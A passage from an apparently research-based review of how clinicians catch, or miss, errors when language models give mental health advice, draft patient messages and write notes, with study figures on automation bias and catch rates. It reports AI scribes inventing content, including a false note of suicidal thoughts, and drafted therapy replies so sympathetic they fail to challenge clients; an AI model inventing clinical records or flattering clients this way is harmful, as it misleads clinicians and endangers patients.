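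Psychiatrists were also less suspicious of AI when a question required them to check the summary against the note. The label had its largest effects on how useful they thought a summary was, how confident they would feel using it, and how much they agreed with a recommendation. It had a smaller effect on their ratings of accuracy, and no significant effect on their judgments of whether the summary included the important information. Maslej and colleagues suggest that the distrust was a mental shortcut, which psychiatrists relied on less once they compared the summary with the note. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, so it still needs a proper test.

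The preference for a colleague was partly reasonable, because Jane's own psychiatrist would know things about her that a program could not. The experiment also measured opinions, and people may still follow advice they have a low opinion of. The clinicians in the antidepressant experiment rated the bad recommendations as slightly less helpful than the good ones, but still made worse choices after seeing them.

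### Advice to treat and advice to wait

Family doctors and other primary care physicians treat much of the depression in the United States, and they have less specialist training to help them judge a program's advice. In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 420 of these doctors a written case. Some considered whether to prescribe a common type of antidepressant, and others whether to refer a patient for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each doctor made an initial judgement, read about an imaginary AI tool and its recommendation, and then made a final decision.

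| First judgement | AI's advice | Changed their decision | Said they would have decided differently without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not treat or refer | Do not treat or refer | 18.2% | 6.1% |
| Do not treat or refer | Treat or refer | 66.7% | 26.7% |
| Treat or refer | Do not treat or refer | 21.6% | 26.5% |
| Treat or refer | Treat or refer | 4.6% | 6.8% |

Some doctors changed their minds even when the AI agreed with them, so the raw figures overstate its influence. Among doctors inclined to do nothing, advice to treat raised the share who changed their minds by about 48 percentage points compared with advice that agreed with them. Among doctors inclined to treat, advice to hold back raised that share by only 17 points.

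Ryan and colleagues suggest that liability may explain the difference. A doctor may feel more legally exposed if she declines a treatment that a program has explicitly recommended, which fits the experiments with mock jurors. The proposed steps were also fairly low-risk, which makes them easier to agree to. More detail about the tool had no noticeable effect.

Two-thirds of the doctors who first thought treatment unnecessary changed their minds after the AI recommended it, but only about a quarter said they would have decided differently without it. Some may not have noticed the influence or may not have wanted to admit it. A service that asks its clinicians how often AI changes their decisions could therefore get an answer that is far too low.

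The cases had no agreed right answer, so changing a decision was not necessarily a mistake. A doctor who reconsiders whether a depressed patient needs treatment may be using the tool as intended. The experiment measured how strongly advice influenced doctors, but not how often they caught an error.

### Referring a child for autism

The program in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does use a language model, but an older kind, BioBERT. BioBERT reads each sentence of a child's record and marks behaviour that matches the official criteria for autism. The program then counts the matches and suggests whether the child is autistic. It underlines the relevant sentences so the clinician can see the basis for the suggestion.

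Twenty-one practising clinicians and trainees, including medical students, each reviewed four real records and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. They had the program's help with two of the four. The researchers deliberately included two children the program was wrong about, without telling the participants.

Participants made the right decision 62.5 per cent of the time when the program's advice was right and 40.0 per cent when it was wrong. After wrong advice, those who had finished their medical training were right in four of six decisions, while trainees were wrong in all four of theirs. When the advice was right, trainees did slightly better than the trained clinicians, making the right decision 69 per cent of the time compared with 56 per cent.

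The mammogram experiment found a similar pattern, but four decisions are too few to show how often trainees in general would go wrong, even though the difference between the groups was statistically significant. The program also brought no clear benefit. Participants were right 57.1 per cent of the time with it and 66.7 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers had accidentally left a sentence in one child's record stating that the child had autism. The program suggested that the child did not. Two of the six people who saw its suggestion made the right decision, compared with three of the six who read the record alone. These groups are too small to prove much by themselves, but four people who saw the suggestion got it wrong even though the record plainly stated the diagnosis.

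Confidence did not indicate accuracy here either. On a scale from 0 to 2, participants' confidence averaged 1.40 when the program was wrong and 1.31 when it was right. A supervisor who checked only the decisions a trainee felt unsure about would miss many errors.

### Suicide risk and therapists' decisions

Most research on AI and suicide risk uses statistical models, not language models, to calculate a score from health records. A study by the Massachusetts General Hospital's Center for Precision Psychiatry covered 89,957 patients at 12 hospitals, according to *Machine learning models boost clinicians' ability to predict suicide risk, study finds* (Becker's Behavioral Health). Clinicians had rated each patient's risk, and the researchers then looked for emergency visits after suicide attempts.

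*Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk*, in MGH Psychiatry News, reports that machine-learning models using the 87 items from clinicians' own assessments predicted suicide attempts significantly better than the clinicians had. When comparing an outpatient who attempted suicide within 90 days with one who did not, the best model gave the first a higher score 87 per cent of the time. In emergency departments, the figure was 76 per cent.

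The clinicians had collected useful information but combined it less accurately than the model did. A psychiatrist who overrules a score from such a model will probably make the prediction less accurate on average, unless she knows something the 87 items don't cover, such as a remark the client made while leaving.

A risk score helps only if someone acts on it. Vanderbilt University's *Risk Model-Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which clinicians decided to assess a patient's risk more often when an alert interrupted them on screen than when they saw an icon they could ignore. Healio's *Features of suicide risk flags detected via machine learning* (2020) reports an earlier study in which most clinicians said that such warnings affected their decisions, and that the effect depended more on which features of the case the warning highlighted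 than on its presence alone.

These studies measured prediction and influence. They did not measure how often clinicians notice when a reassuring score is wrong, which is the error they most need to catch under an assistive-only rule.

The evidence about therapists is weaker still, except on drafted therapy messages. van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, warns that automation bias threatens psychologists' judgement, but relies heavily on experiments with doctors and acknowledges borrowing from other fields where psychology has no direct evidence. This is reasonable as long as nobody treats percentages from studies of doctors as estimates for therapists. It is also uncertain whether results from older systems apply to chatbots. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident text makes automation bias worse, but found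 no study that tested this directly.

### What counts as an error?

Even an attentive psychiatrist may find it hard to tell when a suggestion is wrong. In much of medicine, a scan or a blood test can contradict a diagnosis. But as Raballo, Ravenda and Mira (2025) point out in *Diagnosing schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, psychiatric assessment depends mainly on what people say about their experiences and how they say it. Tests mostly help rule out other causes.

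Psychiatrists who assess the same person often reach different diagnoses. Researchers measure their agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Trials of the current American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, found values from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis. Predictions of suicide are especially poor, and one meta-analysis found clinical judgement only marginally better than chance. Both results appear in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether psychiatrists agree any better about the output of language models.

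Mental health decisions do not show the same pattern. Three certified psychiatrists used a shared scoring guide to rate 360 replies from GPT-5 and three other models to invented users with mental health problems. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and least about ADHD.

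Each psychiatrist was consistently stricter or more lenient on particular points and gave a coherent reason in interviews, so carelessness does not explain their disagreement. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings hides a real disagreement about good care. However, three people are a very small panel, and they judged isolated replies without the history that a treating psychiatrist would have.

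This makes the catch rate harder to define for clinical judgements than for session notes. Any two psychiatrists should agree that a note is wrong if it records a conversation that never happened. But if a model drafts a reply that gently explores a client's suicidal thoughts before mentioning a crisis line, one psychiatrist may approve it and another may call it dangerous, so whether the client receives it depends on who reviews it.

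The same problem affects the experiments. Without advice, the clinicians choosing antidepressants had an average score of 0.357, below the 0.5 that the specialists gave a fair choice. The clinicians may have prescribed badly, or the five specialists, all from the northeastern United States, may have had a narrower view of good prescribing than their colleagues elsewhere. If the second explanation is even partly true, some of the "errors" were differences of opinion.

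A model may be able to help settle such disagreements. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (July 2026), 108 early-career clinicians watched three simulated psychiatric interviews and rated 100 possible symptoms and signs. Pairs of clinicians disagreed in 35.5 per cent of comparisons. In a simulation, letting a language model or a board-certified clinician decide between the two gave more accurate results than picking one of the pair at random. The best models scored higher than about 64 per cent of the clinicians, despite having only transcripts.

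### Slow and ambiguous results

Clinicians could in principle learn from outcomes which suggestions to distrust, but in mental health outcomes arrive late and are hard to interpret. Antidepressants take weeks to work. According to Jacobs and colleagues, about a third of patients are still not in remission after trying up to four antidepressants, so one drug's failure is weak evidence that it was a bad choice. A client may also improve because a crisis at work has passed, which will make a poor recommendation look good.

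Clinicians get even less feedback on suicide risk, because most people at raised risk never make an attempt. Suppose a program wrongly rates 20 clients as low-risk, a clinician accepts every rating, and one client attempts suicide in the next three months. In the other 19 cases, nothing happens to suggest that the rating was wrong. After a few years, she may well trust the program more than she should, and have what looks like good evidence for doing so. Her task is much harder than that of the doctors in the experiment by Vinas, Blanco and Matute, who saw their results at once.

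### What current models tell clinicians

How much this matters depends on what the models recommend. In *Curbside Chatbots*, an audit published in November, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) put 19 written cases to 41 language models from eight developers. They worded each case in three ways, as if a clinician, a relative or the person concerned were asking. They asked five questions about each version, three times each, and collected 35,055 answers. In a second test, 29 of the models scored each treatment on long lists as a first choice for the same cases, from −3 (harmful) to +3 (excellent).

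The audit has no answer key, because experts disagree about many of the treatments, so it measures whether models are consistent but not how often they are right. Most recommendations were conventional, such as cognitive behavioural therapy for generalised anxiety. Two cases probably needed no treatment. The models mostly recommended none for a person with ordinary stress, but they suggested more for someone whose spouse had died three weeks earlier, including supportive therapy in 54 per cent of answers.

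How a clinician phrases a question affects the model's answer. When the researchers asked openly what the model would recommend, only 8 of the 239 options that came up regularly had a negative average rating as a first choice. When they asked about a particular kind of treatment, such as medication or procedures, 136 of 777 did. For obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), 95 per cent of answers to the question about procedures recommended deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, compared with 13 per cent of answers to the open question. Most answers that mentioned the operation reserved it for people for whom other treatments had failed.

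Models also gave clinicians more specific advice and fewer safeguards. They recommended consulting a professional in 95 per cent of answers to relatives and patients, but in 66 per cent of answers to clinicians. For OCD, more than 80 per cent of answers to clinicians recommended adding an antipsychotic drug, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of answers to everyone else, and answers to clinicians were far more likely to include a dose. Some of this difference may arise because the clinician's version of the question always named the disorder, while the other versions often described only symptoms.

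A model may give a counsellor who cannot prescribe the same answer as a psychiatrist, because its only information about the user is that they are a clinician. It makes sense to give a psychiatrist more detail than a patient, but a trainee may need the advice to consult somebody as much as a patient does.

### Too many diagnoses

Flathers and colleagues gave the models straightforward cases, usually with the diagnosis supplied. When models have to make the diagnosis themselves, they tend to overdiagnose. *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 93 teaching cases from a DSM-5 casebook. The best model, GPT-4o, found about 77 per cent of the correct diagnoses, but only about 40 per cent of the diagnoses the models gave were correct.

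The researchers then broke the task into yes-or-no questions taken from an expert handbook, such as whether a symptom had lasted long enough. The share of the models' diagnoses that were correct rose to about 65 per cent, but the share of all correct diagnoses that the models found fell to about 71 per cent.

The same team tested newer models on 106 cases, for which the casebook lists 163 correct diagnoses (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026, *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*).

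| Model | Diagnoses given | Correct | Wrong | Correct diagnoses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 257 | 124 | 133 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 233 | 125 | 108 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 213 | 127 | 86 | 36 |
| o3-pro | 183 | 135 | 48 | 28 |

The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, and they gave fewer wrong diagnoses. All four date from 2025, so current models probably do better. Every model diagnosed at least one disorder in a case where the person had none.

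Sarma and colleagues also had each model check its own list by comparing the diagnoses in pairs and asking whether both were necessary. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this removed 54 wrong diagnoses and 3 correct ones. With o3-pro, it removed 8 wrong ones and 9 correct ones. Better first drafts were harder to improve with a simple check. A clinician who strikes out whatever looks unnecessary could have the same difficulty.

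### Which errors would a clinician notice?

A clinician has a fair chance of spotting an unnecessary diagnosis, because it is written down and she can compare it with the interview. If a model adds post-traumatic stress disorder for a client who never described a trauma, she will probably remove it. She is less likely to question a diagnosis that overlaps with the right one, such as a second anxiety disorder. The early-career clinicians who rated the simulated interviews also tended to see symptoms that the expert panel did not, so some reviewers will make the same mistake as the model. If the extra diagnosis comes with a recommended treatment, the experiment with primary care doctors suggests that many clinicians will go along with it.

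A psychiatrist should usually notice when a model recommends a second-line drug too early. In the audit, 291 of the 293 answers that mentioned antipsychotics for OCD said they were for people who had not responded fully to another treatment, and the psychiatrist can check that against the patient's history. Clinicians may miss a drug that is unsafe because of another illness, even though it should be just as easy to catch. In the antidepressant experiment, bad recommendations lowered clinicians' scores even though the patient descriptions included the medical reason to avoid certain drugs.

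As with session notes, the clinician will probably miss more of what the model leaves out. The best of the 2025 models missed 28 of the 163 diagnoses, about one in six. If she makes her own list before opening the model's, she at least has something to compare it with.

Errors that begin with the clinician are the hardest to notice. All 41 models recommended lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant, for binge-eating disorder, and 92 per cent of answers to a clinician's open question included it. It is the only drug that American regulators have approved for the condition. The models rated the same drug below zero for bulimia, in which people also binge but then try to undo it, often by vomiting. If a client hides the vomiting and her psychiatrist types "binge-eating disorder", the model's answer will match the guidelines and its references will be genuine, but the drug will be a risk to her. The psychiatrist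 won't find the error by checking the answer against the question, because the question contains the wrong diagnosis.

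## Do clinicians catch errors in drafted messages and notes?

Clinicians use language models for writing more than for anything else, and a draft is easier to approve without checking than advice is. A psychiatrist who reads a treatment suggestion still has to decide what to do about it, but she can send a drafted message or file a drafted note unchanged by pressing a button. In the best-known experiment on drafted messages, doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. The figures for notes look much better, but people whose whole job was to correct dictation caught most of the errors.

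### Four faulty drafts out of eighteen

Biro and colleagues ran the experiment on messages in 2025, with 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each doctor read 18 invented patient messages, like those sent through a clinic's online portal, and could edit an AI-drafted reply to each one before "sending" it.

Four of the drafts contained a significant error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled the name of a drug, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in a reply about a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

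The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors left any given error uncorrected. Only five flagged the problem in the reply about the child. One doctor corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply. In a survey afterwards, 75 per cent still agreed that the drafts were safe to use and 90 per cent that they were trustworthy.

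Seven to nine of the 20 doctors (35 to 45 per cent) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four doctors per draft must have edited the text and left the error in. A doctor can shorten a reply and soften its tone without considering whether a vomiting child might have diabetes. The share of drafts that clinicians edit is therefore a poor guide to the share of errors they catch.

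Biro and colleagues think the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts they read were sound. They also suggest that doctors found it hard to think of another diagnosis once the draft had offered a plausible one, and that overworked doctors may welcome anything that might reduce their workload.

The experiment had no group of doctors who wrote their replies from scratch, so it can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft. The patients were also invented, and doctors might read more carefully if the child were real and their own patient. But when a draft misses an emergency, the doctor has to catch it, and most of the doctors in this experiment didn't.

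### What clinicians change in real use

Clinicians with real patients seem much more careful, at least judging by how much they edit. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises 23 studies of drafted replies. In one pilot across psychiatry, primary care, dermatology and oncology, clinicians used only 2.6 per cent of drafts with little or no editing. Several of the same researchers found in a later review, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), that clinicians in live pilots almost always needed to edit a draft before sending it.

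These figures partly reflect how few drafts the clinicians used. In the pilot that included psychiatry, they used 17.5 per cent at first and 35.8 per cent later, and in two other pilots they used 12 and 20 per cent. A clinician who ignores a faulty draft and writes their own reply does keep the error from the patient. But this means some of the protection in these pilots came from clinicians not using the tool, and that protection will shrink as drafts improve and more clinicians rely on them.

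Clinicians check the facts in drafted notes. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues compared the drafts of 200 notes with the versions that 73 clinicians at a Californian medical centre filed. Two commercial AI scribes had written the drafts from recorded consultations. Of 713 edits, 40 per cent concerned tests, procedures or other orders, 30 per cent symptoms, 27 per cent medication and 26 per cent diagnoses (an edit could count under several headings). For example, clinicians added missing doses and deleted symptoms that the patient did not currently have. Only about 7 per cent of edits concerned tone or how certain the note sounded.

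Clinicians did review these notes, but the researchers sampled only edited notes, so the study cannot show how many notes went into the record unedited or which errors remained in the edited ones. How often clinicians correct notes probably varies a good deal. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British family doctors who use AI scribes, 41 per cent said they corrected nearly all the notes and 16 per cent said they corrected a tenth or fewer.

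The most impressive figure for human review comes from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. Review reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on note-taking software, cites these percentages but describes them as a reduction in errors rather than in notes containing errors.

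Zhou and colleagues examined 217 notes that doctors at two American health organisations had dictated in 2016. Software turned the speech into text, a transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed the note. The researchers compared each version with the recording.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition software | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
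| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

The two rounds of review together cut the number of affected notes by about 88 per cent. Transcriptionists made most of that reduction. The doctors then cut the number from 32 to 17, or by about half, although the errors left for them were probably harder to spot.

Some doctors seem to have barely read the notes they signed. Transcriptionists leave a row of question marks where they can't make out a word, for the doctor to fill in, and 16 of the signed notes still contained these marks. In three cases the missing word was clinically significant. A therapist who uses an AI scribe usually has no transcriptionist, so she has to do all the checking herself.

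The software in that study also made different mistakes from those a language model makes. It mistranscribed words, and the results were often obvious nonsense, such as "cereal" for "serial". A language model's note makes sense even where it is wrong.

### When a reviewed draft beats a reply from scratch

A doctor who misses some of a model's errors may still send better replies than she would write alone. In *Editing with AI* (2025), Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues had nine eye doctors in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Different doctors answered each question in three ways: from scratch, by editing a draft from GPT-4o, and by telling the model how to revise its draft. The doctors' colleagues then rated the answers without knowing which method had produced each one.

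Raters judged 14 of the answers written from scratch to be harmful, compared with 7 of the edited drafts and 5 of the drafts revised by instruction. Both kinds of reviewed draft were also more accurate and complete than the answers written from scratch. The doctors corrected some serious mistakes, such as a statement in one draft telling patients that no needle goes into the eye during the operation.

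The doctors did not look very hard for other errors. They edited only 34 of the 144 drafts in the direct-editing condition. One doctor tells his own patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in a draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong". Sharma and colleagues regard this as automation bias, and one of the doctors worried that the drafts were changing how he thought.

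The result is good evidence for assistive use where drafts are mostly sound and doctors' own replies are hurried. The replies doctors wrote from scratch averaged only 90 characters, about one short sentence, which left little room for warnings. Therapists who treat people by message tend to write much more, so a draft may add less to what they would have written.

### Why omissions are harder to see

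Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than false statements, because she can check what the draft says but has no reason to look for missing information if the draft seems complete.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a small audit of drafted discharge notes, illustrates the easier case. One of the 50 drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the false entry, and the least experienced left it in. Six other drafts omitted something, but 21 of the 36 notes that the same doctors had written by hand for those cases left out the same item, so at least some of the omissions probably mattered little.

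O'Kane and colleagues report that AI scribes invent about 1.47 per cent of the sentences in their notes and omit relevant content from about 3.45 per cent of the sentences in the transcript. Reviewers judged 44 per cent of the inventions and 16.7 per cent of the omissions serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or management. Omissions are far more common, however. At these rates, a 50-sentence note drafted from a 300-sentence transcript would usually contain no more than one invented sentence but would leave out about ten pieces of relevant content, one or two of them serious. In a direct comparison, the software omitted less than clinicians did.

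Drafted messages often leave out questions that a clinician would ask. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared clinicians' replies with drafts by three small language models. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 per cent of their replies, while only 2 per cent of drafts by models without special preparation included such a question. The models' drafts included a medical assessment 89 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for clinicians' replies. The drafts tended to give an answer where a clinician would have wanted more information. After the models were further trained on what clinicians include in their replies, 29 per cent of drafts included a question about symptoms.

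*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth's account of the study, describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, but her doctor replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. The advice about diet wasn't false, so a doctor who checked it only for accuracy would have found nothing to correct.

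The same thing could easily happen in therapy. Suppose a client writes that she has stopped seeing friends and has been giving some of her things away. The draft reply praises her for writing and suggests one small social activity for the week, which is standard advice for depression. The therapist may approve it as sensible and warm. But the draft contains no question about suicide, and the therapist will add one only if the client's message has already alarmed her.

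### What the catch rate does to a thousand drafts

The hospital group Mass General Brigham announced in 2024 that 7 per cent of GPT-4's drafted replies would be unsafe if nobody edited them, and that 58 per cent were acceptable as they stood. People often cite the 7 per cent figure.

The study behind the announcement is Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), *The effect of using a large language model*. Six cancer doctors read drafted replies to 100 invented patients, and two doctors assessed each of 56 drafts, which made 156 assessments in total. In 11 of these (7.1 per cent), the doctor saw a risk of severe harm, and in one a risk of death. The share of drafts could be somewhat lower or higher, because 56 drafts were counted twice. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was, like the draft about the child with ketoacidosis.

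Suppose, then, that 70 of every 1,000 drafts are unsafe.

| Catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Unsafe drafts that reach patients |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Biro and colleagues, lowest | about 53 |
| 35% | Biro and colleagues, highest | about 46 |
| 47% | Zhou and colleagues, doctors alone | about 37 |
| 88% | Zhou and colleagues, transcriptionists and doctors | about 9 |

The table combines figures from different settings and is not a forecast for any clinic. The 7 per cent comes from cancer care, the two lowest catch rates from invented messages in primary care, and the other two from dictated notes. The table shows only that, with the same drafts, about six times as many unsafe messages reach patients at the lowest catch rate as at the highest.

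Using a better model can reduce the number of unsafe drafts that get through as much as using a better reviewer. If 10 drafts in 1,000 were unsafe, a clinician who caught a quarter of them would let seven or eight through, slightly fewer than the best reviewers in the table let through. Newer models write better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages without knowing the source of each reply. Drafts from the tool built into Epic, a widely used patient record system, averaged 2.95 out of 5, while drafts from two hospital-run systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The study did not establish that any of the drafts were safe, and reviewers who see fewer bad drafts may look less closely.

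Chen and colleagues also found signs that the doctors adopted the model's judgement along with its wording. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the model's drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160. Editing left the content much the same. With the drafts, agreement between doctors on what a reply should contain rose from a kappa of 0.10 to 0.52. This could be a gain in consistency, but the drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell the patient to come in, so the doctors may have been agreeing on advice that too rarely called for action.

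### Does a draft save time?

Clinics buy these tools mostly to save time, but it is uncertain whether the tools do save time. Sarah Preum, a researcher on the study by Seegmiller and colleagues, fears that doctors will end up "playing AI janitor". According to Dartmouth's account of the study, doctors may spend longer editing a draft than they would have spent writing one.

Seegmiller and colleagues started with 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural American health system, used most of them to train models, and tested the models on much smaller sets. A program compared each draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence, and counted what the clinician would have had to add or delete. The best models would have reduced this editing by 25 to 26 per cent, though the study did not time anyone.

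That saving is modest, but another clinician's reply would have been no better as a draft. It would have reduced the editing by 24 per cent. Much of the editing therefore comes from differences between clinicians, and a doctor who rewrites a draft to suit her style has not necessarily found an error. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the team, says colleagues save about a quarter of their time on short messages. He guesses that a draft helps much only if the doctor changes less than 30 per cent of it. The team still plans to measure how long the editing takes.

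Studies that measured time have found little saving. Researchers at New York University found that drafts cut response times by about 7 per cent, or 20 seconds, though reviewing and editing might offset that saving, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Hu and colleagues describe one pilot in which reading and writing times did not change, though clinicians felt less exhausted, and another in which doctors spent longer reading and sent longer replies. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each drafted note.

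Drafts saved the eye doctors time, but in a way that is a little worrying. They spent 52 seconds on an answer from scratch and an average of 28 seconds when they had a draft. When they edited the draft, though, they took 50 seconds, so the saving came from the three-quarters of drafts they left unchanged. They must have spent about 21 seconds on each of those, which is enough to read a short paragraph once but leaves little time to think about what it lacks.

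### Drafted messages in therapy

Within mental health care, drafting could save the most time in internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy, where clients work through exercises online and write to a therapist, who replies in writing. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (2026), Lamm, Herbener and colleagues tested whether a model could draft these replies in treatment for functional somatic disorder, in which a person has persistent, disabling physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better.

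The researchers wrote five messages from fictitious clients. Experienced therapists answered them, and so did Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024 that a clinic can run on its own computers. The researchers used the model's first answer to each message. Fifty-four psychologists and doctors, mostly in Denmark and Sweden, then rated all ten replies without knowing who or what had written them.

The model's replies and the therapists' replies received almost the same ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model's averaged 4.00 for overall quality and the therapists' 3.96. The model's scored slightly lower for helpfulness (3.85 against 3.93) and higher for empathy (4.31 against 4.08).

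The written comments were less favourable. Raters often called the model's replies polished but generic, and some found them so sympathetic that they failed to challenge the client and might reinforce avoidance. For example, a client might write that she cancelled her planned walk because she felt tired. Praising her for listening to her body would be kind, but the treatment may depend on her taking the walk. If a rater gave that reply 4 for quality and 5 for empathy, the scores would not show the problem. Only 30 of the 54 raters wrote comments, and people may be more likely to comment when something bothers them, so the comments may exaggerate how common the fault was.

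The experiment shows that an ordinary model can write replies that clinicians generally respect. It did not test whether a therapist would catch a bad one, because the raters scored finished replies rather than editing drafts for clients they knew. A reply that challenges the client too little would be hard to catch, because the fault is an omission, makes the message more pleasant to read, and may do harm only over several weeks.

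The therapists took a median of 18 minutes to write each reply, which is why a service might want drafts. Lamm and colleagues warn that managers may raise caseloads once drafts are available, as Stade and colleagues feared. Suppose a therapist writes to each of her 20 clients once a week, which takes six hours. Her manager expects drafts to halve the time and gives her 40 clients. If careful review takes 14 minutes per message, because she has to read the client's message and history as well as the draft, she needs more than nine hours. To finish in the six hours she still has, she would have to spend only nine minutes on each message.

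In this example, the draft saves four minutes per message, but the client is less well protected than if the caseload had stayed at 20. The manager may not notice, because all 40 clients get a well-written reply on time. Lamm and colleagues also worry that therapists who mostly approve drafts may lose their skills.

### Notes that get suicide risk wrong

There is much less evidence about errors in therapy notes. Only two of the 200 notes in the Californian study of clinicians' edits came from psychiatry. The most worrying figures come from *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), an audit of general medical scribes by the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario.

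Ontario's auditor reviewed tests of 20 AI scribes on two simulated consultations, which the province ran before recommending the products to doctors in 2024. Nine scribes invented information, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and even more, 17, missed important details about the patient's mental health (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). Two consultations are a very small test, and the products have probably improved since.

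A health policy communiqué from the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, calls such inaccuracies a manageable risk if buyers are careful and people review the notes. The risk may be manageable for a wrong drug, which a doctor can check against the prescription, but it is harder to be confident of that when a note leaves out details of someone's mental health.

Review has caught at least one serious error about suicide. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers who had used AI transcription tools. One checked a note and found that it indicated a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned any, according to BASW's *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* notes that the institute also found social workers had widely varying ideas of what a "human in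 the loop" does, so others may not check as well.

Clinicians would probably catch a false report of suicidal thoughts more easily than a false denial, because a report is alarming and they would expect to remember the conversation. The invented denial that Cross and colleagues warned of is such a routine sentence that a tired therapist may miss it. It is also more dangerous, because a colleague who sees the client next may assume the risk has already been assessed.

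Even when the therapist asks, the software may get the answer wrong. O'Kane and colleagues report that speech recognition often drops or mishears short replies such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which can mean yes or no. A client who is ashamed of having thought about suicide may well answer this way. Some products automatically delete the recording, which protects the client's privacy but prevents the therapist from checking the answer against it.

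## How do clients fare when the model assists a professional, and when it talks to them directly?

Few trials have tracked how clients fare when a clinician checks a model's work. In the closest comparison so far, people with social anxiety improved almost as much when a model drafted their weekly feedback and a psychologist approved it as when a therapist wrote it. Chatbots that talk to people directly seem to reduce depression slightly. None of the trials compared a model that assists a clinician with one that talks to clients directly.

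### Better wording from untrained helpers

HAILEY is a program that helps users of TalkLife, a large online peer-support platform, reply to posts about people's troubles. Most of these helpers have no training. When one of them starts a reply, HAILEY offers to help, then suggests a new sentence or a replacement for one already written. If the post is about a stressful job, it might suggest changing "Don't worry!" to "It must be a real struggle!" The helper can accept the suggestion with a click, reword it or ignore it.

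Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, randomly gave 139 helpers access to HAILEY and had 161 others write alone. Everyone had a short training in empathy and then answered ten posts. Other TalkLife users compared the replies and judged the one written with HAILEY more empathic 46.9 per cent of the time and the one written alone 37.4 per cent. A program also scored the replies for empathy from 0 to 6. The group with HAILEY averaged 1.77, which is 19.6 per cent higher than the other group's 1.48, but both averages are near the bottom of the scale.

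Helpers who found the writing difficult gained more than the others. They averaged 1.74 with HAILEY and 1.25 without it, compared with 1.79 and 1.60 for everyone else. But they reported the difficulty only after finishing, so using HAILEY may have affected who reported it.

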